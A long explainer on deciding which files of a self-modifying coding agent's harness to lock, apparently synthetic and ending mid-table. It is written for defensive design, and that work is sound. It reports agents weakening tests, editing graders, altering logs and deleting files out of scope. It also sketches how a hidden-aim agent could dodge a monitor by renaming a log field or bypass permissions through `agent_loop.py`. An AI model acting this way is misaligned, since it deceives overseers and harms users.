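# Deciding Which Parts of an AI Agent Harness Are Safety-Relevant

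## What an agent harness is and why an agent might edit its own

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or recall yesterday's work unless other software does those things for it. That software is part of the agent harness, which is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, its tools, the code that selects what it sees, its permissions, the sandbox that confines its commands, the checks on its work and the logs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it.

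Engineers used to write the harness for the agent. Coding agents now write much of it themselves, so someone has to decide which harness files an agent may change freely and which need protection. The strongest protection is a lock, a barrier enforced outside the agent's reach that stops the agent from changing a file but not from reading it. For example, a repository server that rejects the agent's edits to certain paths is a lock, provided the agent cannot reconfigure the server. A prompt instruction to leave a file alone is not a lock, because the model can ignore it. A read-only flag is not a lock either if the agent's user account can clear it.

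### Where a harness begins and ends

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for being a harness. A harness runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, without which the system would answer once and stop. It gives the model tools to perceive and alter an environment. It manages what enters and leaves the model's input. It also has at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions. Without such a control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported. If every harness contains controls on its agent, an agent that can edit any part of its harness can also edit those controls.

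A harness includes configuration as well as code. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts the choice of model, the token limits and the rules that send different subtasks to different models as part of the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) excludes the model's weights, its training data and the target environment, such as the codebase the agent is working on. That last exclusion fails for a self-modifying agent, meaning one that can change the harness its later runs will use, because the codebase it is working on is the harness.

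In machine learning, "harness" also has an older sense, the evaluation harness, which runs a finished agent on a set of tasks and scores it. An agent harness instead wraps a model and operates while the agent works.

Harnesses vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has roughly 100 lines, which contain a loop, one prompt template, one tool, a message list and two limits. All the systems they examined total about four million lines. Anyone could sort Mini-SWE-Agent's files by hand in a minute, but nobody could do that for a product on the scale of the others.

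### One step of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a program that reads dates. The agent has opened the test file and is about to take its next step.

The step begins with context assembly, the code that selects, orders, shortens and formats the model's input. The harness has to supply the task's history again at every call, so it combines the standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier steps and the tool definitions. A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, description and argument format. If the history is too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, the harness shortens the older parts.

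The harness then sends this text to the model, which replies with a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run the one failing test from the command line. The tool call is only text, so nothing has run yet. Parsing code turns it into a tool name and arguments. Faults at this stage can make an attempt fail even when the model has found the right fix. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes runs in which this happened because the editing tool rejected the format of the patch.

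The harness then checks the request against a set of permission rules. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, deny it or require a person's approval. For example, the harness might run a test automatically but wait for approval before deleting a directory. A permitted command runs in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files, network addresses and processes it can reach. The harness captures the output, trims it, writes the request and the result to a log, and adds the result to the history that the next step starts from.

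A long task takes dozens or hundreds of such steps. When the model's output signals that the job is done, some harnesses run a test suite before accepting it and send any failures back to the model as new input. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness by these decisions: what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, when checks run and when a run may stop.

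### Eight components in three bands

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components and group them into three bands. The cognitive band determines what the agent can do, the control band determines what it is allowed to do, and the assurance band checks and sustains its behavior.

| Band | Component | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Orchestration and planning | How the agent splits up a task, orders its actions and stops |
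| Cognitive | Context and memory | What the model sees and what carries over between steps and sessions |
| Cognitive | Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how model output becomes action |
| Cognitive | Operational knowledge | Lasting instructions and procedures |
| Control | Sandboxing | Boundaries on files, network, processes and the host machine |
| Control | Permission model | Which actions run automatically, need approval or are forbidden |
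| Assurance | Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on outputs, and the records used for diagnosis |
| Assurance | Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and time limits |

They keep a component only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and can plausibly change capability, safety, auditability or cost. Sandboxing and permissions both count as "security", but they fail separately, so locking one leaves the other open. If the permission rules are too loose, a process can destroy the user's work without leaving its sandbox, and even the most cautious approval policy cannot contain a process that has escaped.

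The components are functions, though, and a repository consists of files. One file may serve three components, and one component may be spread over ten files, so the table provides terms for discussing a harness but not a way to sort its files.

### Why agents edit harness code

The simplest reason an agent might edit its own harness is that a harness is software, and models now do most of the programming at leading laboratories. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the share prospectus covered in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a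 whole set of changes. The prospectus also describes engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing the work, so the 90% figure shows who writes the code more than who decides what goes into it. Claude's share of Claude Code, which is itself a harness, is also roughly 90%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

Harnesses also need constant adjustment. Shah and Kathrotia note that a harness tuned for one model often does worse with another, so each new model can require more tuning, and that manual tuning frequently stalls or breaks tasks that used to work. Much of the work is reading logs. An agent can go through hundreds of failed runs, notice that a shell tool keeps losing its working directory, write a patch and test it on held-out tasks. Shah and Kathrotia organize this process into a cycle of diagnosis, proposal, validation and deployment,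 and some research agents already rewrite the improvement procedure as well.

Changes to a harness can greatly improve performance, whoever writes them. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 169 software-repair tasks in which one package of harness changes, with the model held fixed, raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. Harness changes can also have large effects on safety. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary OpenAI experiments on how readily its models break into computer systems outside their assigned task. The measured tendency can fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, relative to the research setup used in OpenAI's evaluations. This result comes from one developer's test and may not apply to other developers. Still, it means that a team tuning harness files for performance may also be changing safety, intentionally or not.

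### The dilemma

Locking a short list of files can leave other safety-relevant parts of the harness open to edits. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval requirement for that tool. None of these edits has to look like a loss of control, but together they weaken the checks and widen the agent's authority. Locking the approval rules alone would stop only the last edit.

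Making a better list requires knowledge of the code that people may no longer have. InfoQ reports that the Claude Code team believes nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. A list compiled from memory will include files with "permission" or "sandbox" in their names, but will probably miss a formatting routine that happens to drop warnings from the model's input.

Locking everything avoids that mistake but ends automated maintenance, because every repair, down to a misspelled error message, would wait for a person. Anthropic's engineers are moving the other way. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a search for the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo). A total lock would also reduce safety in one way, since fixes for faults in the permission code would wait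 in the same queue as everything else.

The Claude Code team told the software developer Simon Willison that people still review critical changes by hand, while automated review increasingly covers the "outer layers" of the product. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), reports that a classifier sets how many human approvals each change needs. It also reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that had to be undone fell by more than 40%.

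Those are good numbers for ordinary quality, but they are weaker evidence about safety. A team undoes the changes whose harm it notices, and a loosened permission rule may not break anything noticeable. Automated review can also miss problems. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. One developer's logs cannot give a general error rate, but they are a reason not to rely on the first review alone.

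A tiered process also needs a way to tell critical changes from outer ones. It is an open question whether a principled rule can do this, or whether anyone who traces the connections between files far enough will count every file as safety-relevant.

### A repository of sixteen entries

A small invented harness makes the question concrete. Its agent repairs software for users and also maintains the repository below.

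| Entry | What it does |
|---|---|
| `system_prompt.md` | Holds the standing instructions that go into every model call |
| `tool_schemas.json` | Holds the tool definitions |
| `context_builder.py` | Assembles the text that the model sees at each step |
| `compactor.py` | Shortens old context when the history grows too long |
| `agent_loop.py` | Runs the cycle of steps, parses tool calls and ends the run |
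| `model_routes.yaml` | Chooses which model handles which kind of task |
| `permissions.yaml` | Lists the actions to allow, deny or refer to a person |
| `permission_check.py` | Compares each tool call with those rules |
| `sandbox_profile` | Sets the files, network addresses and processes that commands can reach |
| `logger.py` | Writes a record of each step |
| `log_schema.json` | Defines the fields in each record |
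| `grader.py` | Scores the agent's work and proposed changes to the harness |
| `safety_tests/` | Tries forbidden actions and checks that the harness blocks them |
| `requirements.lock` | Pins the exact versions of the outside libraries the harness uses |
| `build.sh` | Turns the source files into the program that runs |
| `ui_theme.css` | Sets the colors and fonts of the user interface |

The name `requirements.lock` follows a programming convention and doesn't mean the file is locked in the sense used above. The agent can edit it like any other file unless something else prevents it.

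Most of these entries take part in every step of a run. `build.sh` and `requirements.lock` are used before the agent starts, and `grader.py` and `safety_tests/` may run only after it has finished. A typical maintenance job involves files from more than one group. For example, users might complain that the agent forgets their instructions in long sessions. The agent reads the logs, finds that `compactor.py` is discarding early messages, rewrites the shortening rule, adjusts `context_builder.py` to match and adds a line to `system_prompt.md`. These edits change what the model will see at every later step of every long session, even though the agent never opened `permissions.yaml` or `sandbox_profile`.

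## Naming what the locks must protect

Whether the rewritten `compactor.py` is safety-relevant depends on what the locks are for, so two engineers who agree on what the edit does can still disagree about locking the file. If the team wants to guarantee that no tool call runs without a permission check, the edit leaves that guarantee intact, because `permission_check.py` still examines every call. The edit matters a great deal if the team wants the agent to respect a user's restrictions to the end of a long session, because code that shortens the model's input can drop a restriction from it. Shah and Kathrotia list this among the recurring failures of self-improving harnesses.

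A protected property is the specific thing a lock exists to preserve. It should be precise enough that someone could observe its failure. "No command contacts a network address outside the approved list" meets that standard, while "The agent is safe" is too vague. From the precise version, the team also knows to start looking in `sandbox_profile`.

### Four readings of "safety-relevant"

On the broadest-sounding reading, a part of the harness is safety-relevant if changing it alters the agent's behavior at all. This behavior reading is attractive because nobody has to predict which changes in behavior will be harmful. But most maintenance edits are meant to change behavior, so this reading leads to locking nearly the whole harness. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) comes close to this reading when it calls the prompts, tests, tools, model routes and review rules of its self-rewriting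 agent all security-relevant.

Under the narrower limits reading, a part counts if changing it could defeat an enforced limit, which is a restriction that code or the operating system imposes whatever the model outputs. The permission check and the sandbox are the obvious examples. The operator's power to stop the agent or restore an earlier version also counts, because people need a way to end a run when some other limit fails. Razzhigaev and colleagues require the same of the supervising software that sits outside their agent's editable code.

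Under the evidence reading, a part is safety-relevant if changing it could falsify grades or records. This covers the logs and the evaluator (the tests, graders and scoring code used to judge an agent or a proposed change to it). An edit to these parts can hide what the agent did, even if it leaves every limit on the agent in place. For a self-modifying agent, grades also determine which edits are kept, so one corrupted grader can let through many later faults.

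Storing logs where the agent can't write to them protects them only in part. Gertler and colleagues point out that protected storage cannot show that the log captured every event, or that a recorded action matches the action that ran. They recommend recording changes at the point where they take effect and comparing the log with an independent observation of the configuration. The locks therefore need to keep the log true to what happened, which is more demanding than preventing anyone from altering the file.

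Under the last reading, a part counts if changing it would undermine a premise of the developer's argument that the system is safe. Developers often call this argument a safety case when they write it out in full. Its premises might be that the sandbox blocks network access, that a person approves every deletion, and that the model rarely strayed from its task during testing. The third premise concerns the model's conduct and holds only for the configuration the developer tested. If OpenAI based a safety argument on the 100-fold drop in break-ins that it measured under its production harness and system prompt, the argument would depend on both that harness and that prompt.

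### Five edits compared

Suppose the agent makes five edits to the sixteen-entry repository:

- In `system_prompt.md`, it deletes the sentence "Ask before deleting files you did not create."
- In `tool_schemas.json`, it changes the description of a deletion tool from "permanently deletes a file" to "tidies up a file".
- In `log_schema.json`, it renames the field `command` to `cmd`.
- In `permissions.yaml`, it widens a rule so that requests to any website run without approval.
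- In `ui_theme.css`, it changes the blue parts of the interface to green.

| Edit | Alters behavior? | Could defeat an enforced limit? | Could falsify grades or records? | Undermines the safety argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the caution | Yes | No | No | If the argument relies on the caution or on tests run with it |
| Rewording the tool description | Yes | Only if people see the description when approving a call | No | If the argument relies on tests run with the old wording |
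| Renaming the log field | Only if the agent reads its logs | Only if an automatic stop depends on the field | Yes, if a monitor searches for the old name | If the argument relies on that monitor |
| Widening the permission rule | Yes | Yes | Only if the new access reaches the grader or the logs | Yes, if the argument relies on restricted web access |
| Recoloring the interface | No | Only if it hides an approval warning | No | Only if the argument relies on people seeing that warning |

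The widened permission rule is the edit that most clearly needs protection, and the new color scheme is normally the one that most clearly doesn't. Whether the other three need it depends on the reading. Deleting the caution changes behavior and may remove a premise, but it leaves every enforced limit in place and the records accurate.

The renamed log field shows that the behavior reading is not simply the most cautious of the four. The agent may carry out its task as before, while a monitor that searches for `command` finds nothing and reports that the agent ran no forbidden commands. A team that locked only the parts that shape the agent's work on tasks would lock the prompt but leave its monitoring open to edits.

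Many of the answers also depend on something outside the edited file. Nobody can tell from `ui_theme.css` alone whether a color matters. If the new theme prints approval warnings in white on a white background, a person may approve a dangerous command without seeing the warning, and the approval requirement no longer limits the agent. A team could move the style of those warnings to a separate locked file and leave the agent free to change every other color.

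### The case for a narrow rule

Shah and Kathrotia combine the limits and evidence readings into one invariant, a condition that must hold through every change. An editable harness "must never control its own permission boundaries, grading harness, or audit logs". In the sample repository, this rule directly covers `permissions.yaml`, `permission_check.py`, `sandbox_profile`, `grader.py`, `safety_tests/`, `logger.py` and `log_schema.json`. The other nine entries appear to stay editable.

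That count is too low, because "control" covers more than "edit". `agent_loop.py` calls `permission_check.py`, so an agent that removed the call would control its own permissions without opening any of the seven files. The invariant specifies properties to protect, but someone still has to trace the code to find every file they depend on.

The permission part of the rule is more flexible than a file lock. Shah and Kathrotia ask that a modified harness never have broader access to files, networks or subprocesses than the version it came from. An agent could then tighten `permissions.yaml` but not loosen it, whereas a lock would prevent both. Enforcing this condition requires a reliable program, outside the agent's reach, that can check whether one set of rules is broader than another. The comparison is easy for a list of websites and much harder for patterns that match shell commands.

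One argument for the narrow rule is that locks can secure these properties but not good conduct. Read-only storage enforced by the operating system prevents the model from directly tampering with a grader, whatever the model outputs. Locking `system_prompt.md` would preserve its text, but the model could still disregard it.

Shah and Kathrotia saw this happen in an experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model. A second model wrote a file of rules for the agent, and the first rule forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. On one set of 20 bug-fixing tasks, the agent finished without verification in 6 cases, up from 3 before the file existed. A harness that blocked such exits in code reduced the number to zero. With only 20 tasks, the increase could be chance, but the written rule clearly did not stop the agent from finishing without verification.

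The narrow rule also limits the damage from mistakes elsewhere. If the permission rules and the sandbox hold, a bad prompt can't lead to anything worse than the worst action they allow. If the grades and logs are accurate, people have a good chance of noticing the harm and undoing the edit. How much this protects people depends on what the permissions allow. An agent that may publish code to thousands of users can do lasting harm without exceeding any limit, and restoring an old prompt won't recall the code.

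Finally, the rule still allows most useful edits. In the same experiment, the second model could edit the harness code for context, control, tools and the check before finishing. It changed one part at a time, each change had to pass validation, and the final grading took place outside the harness. The agent solved 16 of 40 held-out tasks with the improved harness and 2 of 40 with the original. The experiment measured bug fixing, so it cannot show that the edits were safe, but it does show that a team can protect the grader from edits and still gain a lot from automated changes elsewhere in the harness.

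The check before finishing was open to edits in this experiment, and the version the second model wrote let unverified work through on the agent's last permitted turn. This did not corrupt the results, because a separate grader scored them. A check that helps the agent do better work can stay editable, as long as nobody treats it as the evidence that the work is good.

### Conduct that only prompts sustain

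The main objection to the narrow rule is that much of what people want from an agent is not backed by an enforced limit. To measure how much, Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used a language model to pick out 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers write standing instructions for Claude Code. The model then looked for a built-in control in Claude Code that could enforce each rule without extra programming. Two security practitioners independently labeled a sample of 180 instructions to check the results.

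Only about 4 to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. The strictest standard gave 4.4%. For example, a permission rule can enforce "do not run `rails credentials`" by blocking exactly that command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none checks the contents of a commit for secrets.

An agent could delete that second sentence without defeating any built-in limit or falsifying any record, so the narrow rule would allow the edit, even though it could greatly change the agent's conduct. Yan cites a 2026 review by Rashidi as reporting that removing one sentence about a task's scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%. This is a single secondhand figure, and other sentences may matter far less. Shah and Kathrotia's rule file did little to restrain its agent. Instructions seem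 to influence conduct without reliably controlling it. That makes them poor guarantees, but it doesn't justify letting an agent delete them without review.

Defenders of the narrow rule can reply that a team should turn important instructions into code, which Yan's data suggest would work for many rules but not all. The classifier labeled about half of the 870 rules as checkable by added code, such as a secret scanner. It labeled another 21% as needing open-ended judgment and 11% as depending on information the platform cannot see, such as whether someone had approved an action. Nobody checked this part of the classification by hand. If it is roughly right, about a third of the written security rules would still depend on how the model interprets them.

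The real gap may be smaller than Yan's headline figure. Most of the rules came from new projects, and many of the projects had attracted little attention. Rules without a built-in control may also still be protected by checks the study could not detect, such as tests a team runs before releasing code.

The safety-argument reading handles these cases better in principle, because it would protect a sentence in the prompt whenever the developer relies on it. But if a developer argues that the agent is safe because it behaved well in testing, every part of the harness that shaped its behavior in those tests becomes a premise, and the team has to lock nearly every file, as under the behavior reading. An argument that rests on enforced limits has far fewer premises, but the developer then has to show that even a badly behaved agent could do only tolerable harm within those limits. So how much a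 team must lock depends partly on the kind of safety argument it makes.

### Where a bad edit might come from

The boundary also depends on what the team expects to go wrong, because a lock that isn't needed to prevent honest mistakes may be essential for preventing deliberate attempts to avoid oversight.

Accidents can happen in any file. In one of Shah and Kathrotia's examples, a new output filter trims the error trace that a new verification step needs to read, so two edits that work separately fail together. But accidents don't tend to avoid the checks, so tests, review and an easy way to undo changes are the natural defenses, and a team that fears only accidents can leave most files open. That team does need good tests, and Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half of the lines and branches in the code that handles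 the model. Even a change meant to improve safety can go wrong by accident. When a team tightens its permission rules, the stored scores of older harness versions go out of date, and an unsafe old version may survive because its score still looks good.

An optimizer that selects edits by score puts much more pressure on the evaluator. If a system tries hundreds of edits and keeps whichever scores best, it will tend to keep any edit that exploits a flaw in the grading, even if the flaw is rare and no one intended to exploit it. Shah and Kathrotia report that self-improving agents frequently weaken test assertions, hide error codes or edit scoring scripts when they have write access to those files. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI tampered with the company's cloud environment in activity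 that targeted its automated evaluation systems.

A lock may not be enough against this kind of pressure, because it stops an agent from changing a file but not from reading it. An agent that can read the hidden tests can write code that passes them and does nothing else. Coding agents have also searched a project's version history to find how a human fixed the bug they were supposed to fix. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping test suites outside the sandbox and removing the version history from the environment. In the sample repository, that would mean both locking `grader.py` and hiding it from an agent whose edits it scores.

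The parts of the harness that store text become more safety-relevant when poisoned input is a threat. An outsider might plant instructions in a web page, a bug report or a training task, and the agent might copy them into its own harness. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disabled security checks in later, clean tasks. One such rule turned off the verification of secure web connections. An agent following that rule could produce vulnerable software for its users without any change to its own permissions, grades or logs. The invariant alone would not cover this, so Shah and Kathrotia add a separate requirement to treat saved memories and learned rules as untrusted and to track where they came from. They acknowledge that this tracking mostly detects poisoning after the fact. A team worried about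 this threat would watch `system_prompt.md` and `tool_schemas.json` far more closely than a team worried only about accidents.

The hardest case is an agent that pursues hidden aims. It could choose edits because a reviewer would overlook them, or split one harmful change into several that look harmless. It could also rename the one log field that the monitor depends on, a change that a test is less likely to catch than an accidental rename.

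There is little direct evidence of this threat in harness maintenance. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits showing that agents in commercial coding products can alter or delete their local logs, but this doesn't show that the agents have a motive to do so. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no resistance to shutdown during a 161-day deployment in which their agent modified itself. That is mildly reassuring about one agent, though an agent hiding its aims might have had no reason to resist openly.

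The narrow rule is strong against a hidden aim because an enforced limit works even if nobody recognizes the bad edit. But this holds only if the list of locked files is complete. If a team locked all seven obvious files and forgot `agent_loop.py`, it would have stopped most accidents, but an agent looking for a way around the permission check would need only that one file.

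## How prompts, tool definitions and context code change what an agent does

An agent can also change its later behavior by editing what the model reads, without touching the permission check or the code that calls it. In the sample repository, `system_prompt.md`, `tool_schemas.json`, `context_builder.py` and `compactor.py` shape the text that reaches the model, and `model_routes.yaml` determines which model receives it. None of these files enforces a limit, so the case for protecting them depends on how much they change what the agent does.

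Many experiments have tested how prompts, tool definitions and context code affect agents, but most measure only task success, typically the share of bugs that an agent fixes according to tests it can't see. These scores provide little information about safety. Qu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) that an agent can destroy a company's production credentials and still pass every test if it also completes the task.

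### Instructions and task success

An instruction affects an agent only as part of the model's input. The user's request, the results of earlier steps and other instructions are also in that input and can weaken the instruction's effect. How much they weaken it may differ between models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, ran the largest of these tests, using Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and kept the 58 tasks that the agent solved once or twice in three attempts without rules, because tasks that it always or never solved could not have shown a difference. They compared seven kinds of rules file with no file. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either rules chosen by experts or rules files drawn at random from GitHub.

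Zhang and colleagues conclude that having some rules encourages more careful work and that the content of the rules matters much less. Even the evidence for the first claim is thin. No single comparison was statistically significant, so they rely on all seven rule files having beaten the baseline, and all seven were compared with the same baseline. In a second experiment on the same tasks, the agent solved 60.3% with no rules. The expert and random files beat that figure by only 3.5 points, and at least three of the other files fall below it. Since two sets of runs without rules differed by 10 points, a 14-point gain from adding rules is not very convincing. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

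A small average effect can hide a large effect on one agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave the same 278-word rules file to four coding agents working in small, purpose-built repositories. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The score of the fourth, Codex CLI, fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

The drop came from two rules that conflicted on these tasks. One required the agent to add idempotency keys, which are identifiers that let a server recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The other required it to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify these keys. Codex CLI added them anyway and failed many of the hidden tests. In 11 of its 36 steps, it passed the tests it wrote itself and reported that the work was complete, but passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

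Codex CLI scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the drop. The size of the drop is less certain, because the 11 steps come from only four repositories and Dhuri ran each combination once. Both rules look sensible, and a reviewer could easily have approved them.

### Instructions and out-of-scope actions

The rise from 0 to 17.1% that Yan cites secondhand comes from an experiment by Qu and colleagues. They gave coding agents harmless requests in folders that contained something the agent should leave alone. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder that holds temporary files and `.env.old`, which looks like trash but is the only copy of the production credentials. If the agent deletes that file, the run counts as out of scope. A fixed program, rather than another model, scored each run from logs and snapshots of the files.

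Qu and colleagues tested three models in Claude Code on 76 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating the scope of the user's consent. Removing the block raised the rate of out-of-scope runs from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three increases were statistically significant. The block was part of the user's request, not the system prompt, but the harness sends both to the model as text. This is good evidence that deleting a few sentences can make an agent less safe even when its permissions stay the same.

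It is hard to say how much less safe agents are without the consent block. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and they regard the result as an upper bound. When they also varied four other features, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. The small set also gave unstable results. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 without the consent block went out of scope in 6.6% of runs instead of 21.1%.

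Rewording a restriction may matter less than deleting it. *ScopeBench* (2026) compared two versions of the same limits, a short casual message and a formal brief with numbered rules, and found no significant difference in the violation rate pooled across models. This is mildly reassuring about an agent that rephrases a line of `system_prompt.md`, but the study was a pilot, and a pooled average could hide one model that responds badly, as Codex CLI did to Dhuri's file.

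Dhuri also tried to measure safety by planting temptations, such as a forbidden web route and an overly powerful access token. The agents rarely took them. In 90 steps behind a filter that blocked forbidden requests, the agents made 3 attempts without the rules file and 2 with it. In all five runs without the file, one agent, OpenCode, used an access token it had found. In the five runs with the file, it tried once, and the filter blocked the attempt. A script error kept the filter switched on in most of the runs that mattered, so the study can't show what the rules file would have done without the filter.

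### A written rule compared with code

Shah and Kathrotia compared a written rule with a block in code on Gemini 3.8 Flash, using 20 tasks from a repository that played no part in developing the harness. Unverified exits rose from 3 to 6 runs in 20 with the rule and fell to zero with the block. The increase does not show that the rule backfired, because if the rule had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 45% of the time.

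The pattern also disappeared when Shah and Kathrotia ran the same harnesses with Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model. Argon made no unverified exits with the original harness or the written rule, and one with the gated code.

Even the fall to zero on Flash has more than one possible cause, because the gated harness also had new context and tool code, and an agent that no longer fills its context window with old output may be less likely to stop early. The better reason to trust the gate is that anyone can read its conditions. It ends a run only if the change is not empty, the edited Python files compile and a test run after the edit succeeds. The one unverified exit on Argon happened under the gate's known exception for the last permitted turn. Twenty runs can reveal an exception like that, but they are far too few to estimate how often a prompt fails.

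### Tool definitions

The model receives a tool's definition but not its code, so a new description can change which tool it picks even if every tool works as before. Changing a tool's code can also affect what the model does next, because the tool's output becomes part of the model's next input.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this second effect in a product that people were using. The researchers ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, twice each on 50 bug-fixing tasks, with the same model throughout. Version 0.1.5 rewrote the search tools and changed the format in which tool output reaches the model. Average tool calls per task rose from 7.3 to 10.6, and the agent used 52% more tokens, the small units in which models process text. It solved 26.0% of the tasks, the same as the day before. The release contained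 four other changes, but the researchers trace the extra work to the new search tools and output format. Both changes had passed all the project's automated tests.

That case concerns how tools work and what they return. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on tool descriptions, in which agents were worse at choosing the right action with overlapping descriptions than with a minimal shell. This finding also concerns performance.

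The safety evidence comes mainly from attacks. Gertler and colleagues describe poisoned tool definitions and the "rug pull", in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. These attacks show that a bad definition can misdirect an agent, but none of these studies measures how often a well-meant rewording would do so. For example, describing the sample repository's deletion tool as one that "tidies up a file" could easily lead to lost files.

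### Context assembly and compaction

Many harnesses shorten a long history by asking a model to summarize it and then replacing the original with the summary, a process called compaction. The summary is meant to let the agent continue its work, so it mostly covers the goal, the current state and the next steps. A user's restriction doesn't fall under any of these, so the summary can easily omit it.

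In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described telling her OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting and then watching it delete her inbox. The incident prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to test a similar task in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion.

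Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary omitted the user's restriction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. The agent therefore deleted emails in about 37% of sessions where the summary omitted the restriction and 8% of those where it kept it. The difference is large, although the sessions are not fully independent because they combine 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message.

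Repeating the restriction right after compaction helped only partly, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary also misstated the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions about what to delete. Repeating the restriction may not fully correct that kind of error.

Compactors lose instructions in other settings too. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 restrictions and preferences into 50 long chats, 50 tool-using sessions and 50 research sessions. The compactors they tested kept only 17% on average. They also examined 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, in sessions where coding agents worked on those issues, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them. Retention was much higher with shorter histories, at about 90% in one set of sessions at 10,000 tokens.

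The compactor's prompt also affected retention. With the same model writing the summaries, switching between two existing summarization prompts changed retention by an average of 14.5 points in the tool-using and research sessions. In one comparison, retention was 18.5% with one prompt and 36.3% with the other. An agent that rewrites the prompt inside `compactor.py` could therefore halve the number of user restrictions the summaries keep, through an edit that doesn't mention permissions.

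Wang and colleagues tested a fairly simple repair, in which a small model copied each restriction from the user's messages into a separate list and the harness attached that list to the summary. More than 90% of the restrictions survived, and the model's compliance in a two-choice test rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. In the sample repository, a team could put the copying step in its own file and protect it more strictly than the rest of the compactor. The team would still need to make sure that `context_builder.py` passes the list to the model.

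An optimizer scored only on task success isn't rewarded for adding such a list, but it can be rewarded for compacting more. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, one accepted edit shortened tool results more than two turns old and added a short status line. It cut token use and raised the solve rate fivefold on the 20 tasks used for development and validation. That is a small sample, but the gain is consistent with how the original agent usually failed, which was by using up its turns rereading large files. The edit shortened tool output, not user messages, so it may have been harmless. But the experiment measured only solved bugs and token use, which would not have revealed a lost restriction.

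### Default settings

A setting such as the turn limit can change an agent's conduct without any change to its instructions. Shah and Kathrotia's optimizer proposed raising the limit from 12 to 18 turns. The agent then solved more of the 12 development tasks but fewer of the 8 validation tasks, and it exceeded its token budget, so the validation step rejected the edit. In a less restricted version of the experiment, a rewrite of the whole harness raised the limit to 28. That harness solved 17 of 40 held-out tasks, up from 2, and used nearly four times as many tokens per task. Both results concern task success and token use, but a higher limit might also affect safety, since a longer run gives the agent more chances to go out of scope and triggers compaction more often.

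Another important setting is whether the agent asks before continuing. Qu and colleagues ran three models in each of four harnesses, on about 500 scenarios for each pairing, and recorded the share of runs with an out-of-scope action:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
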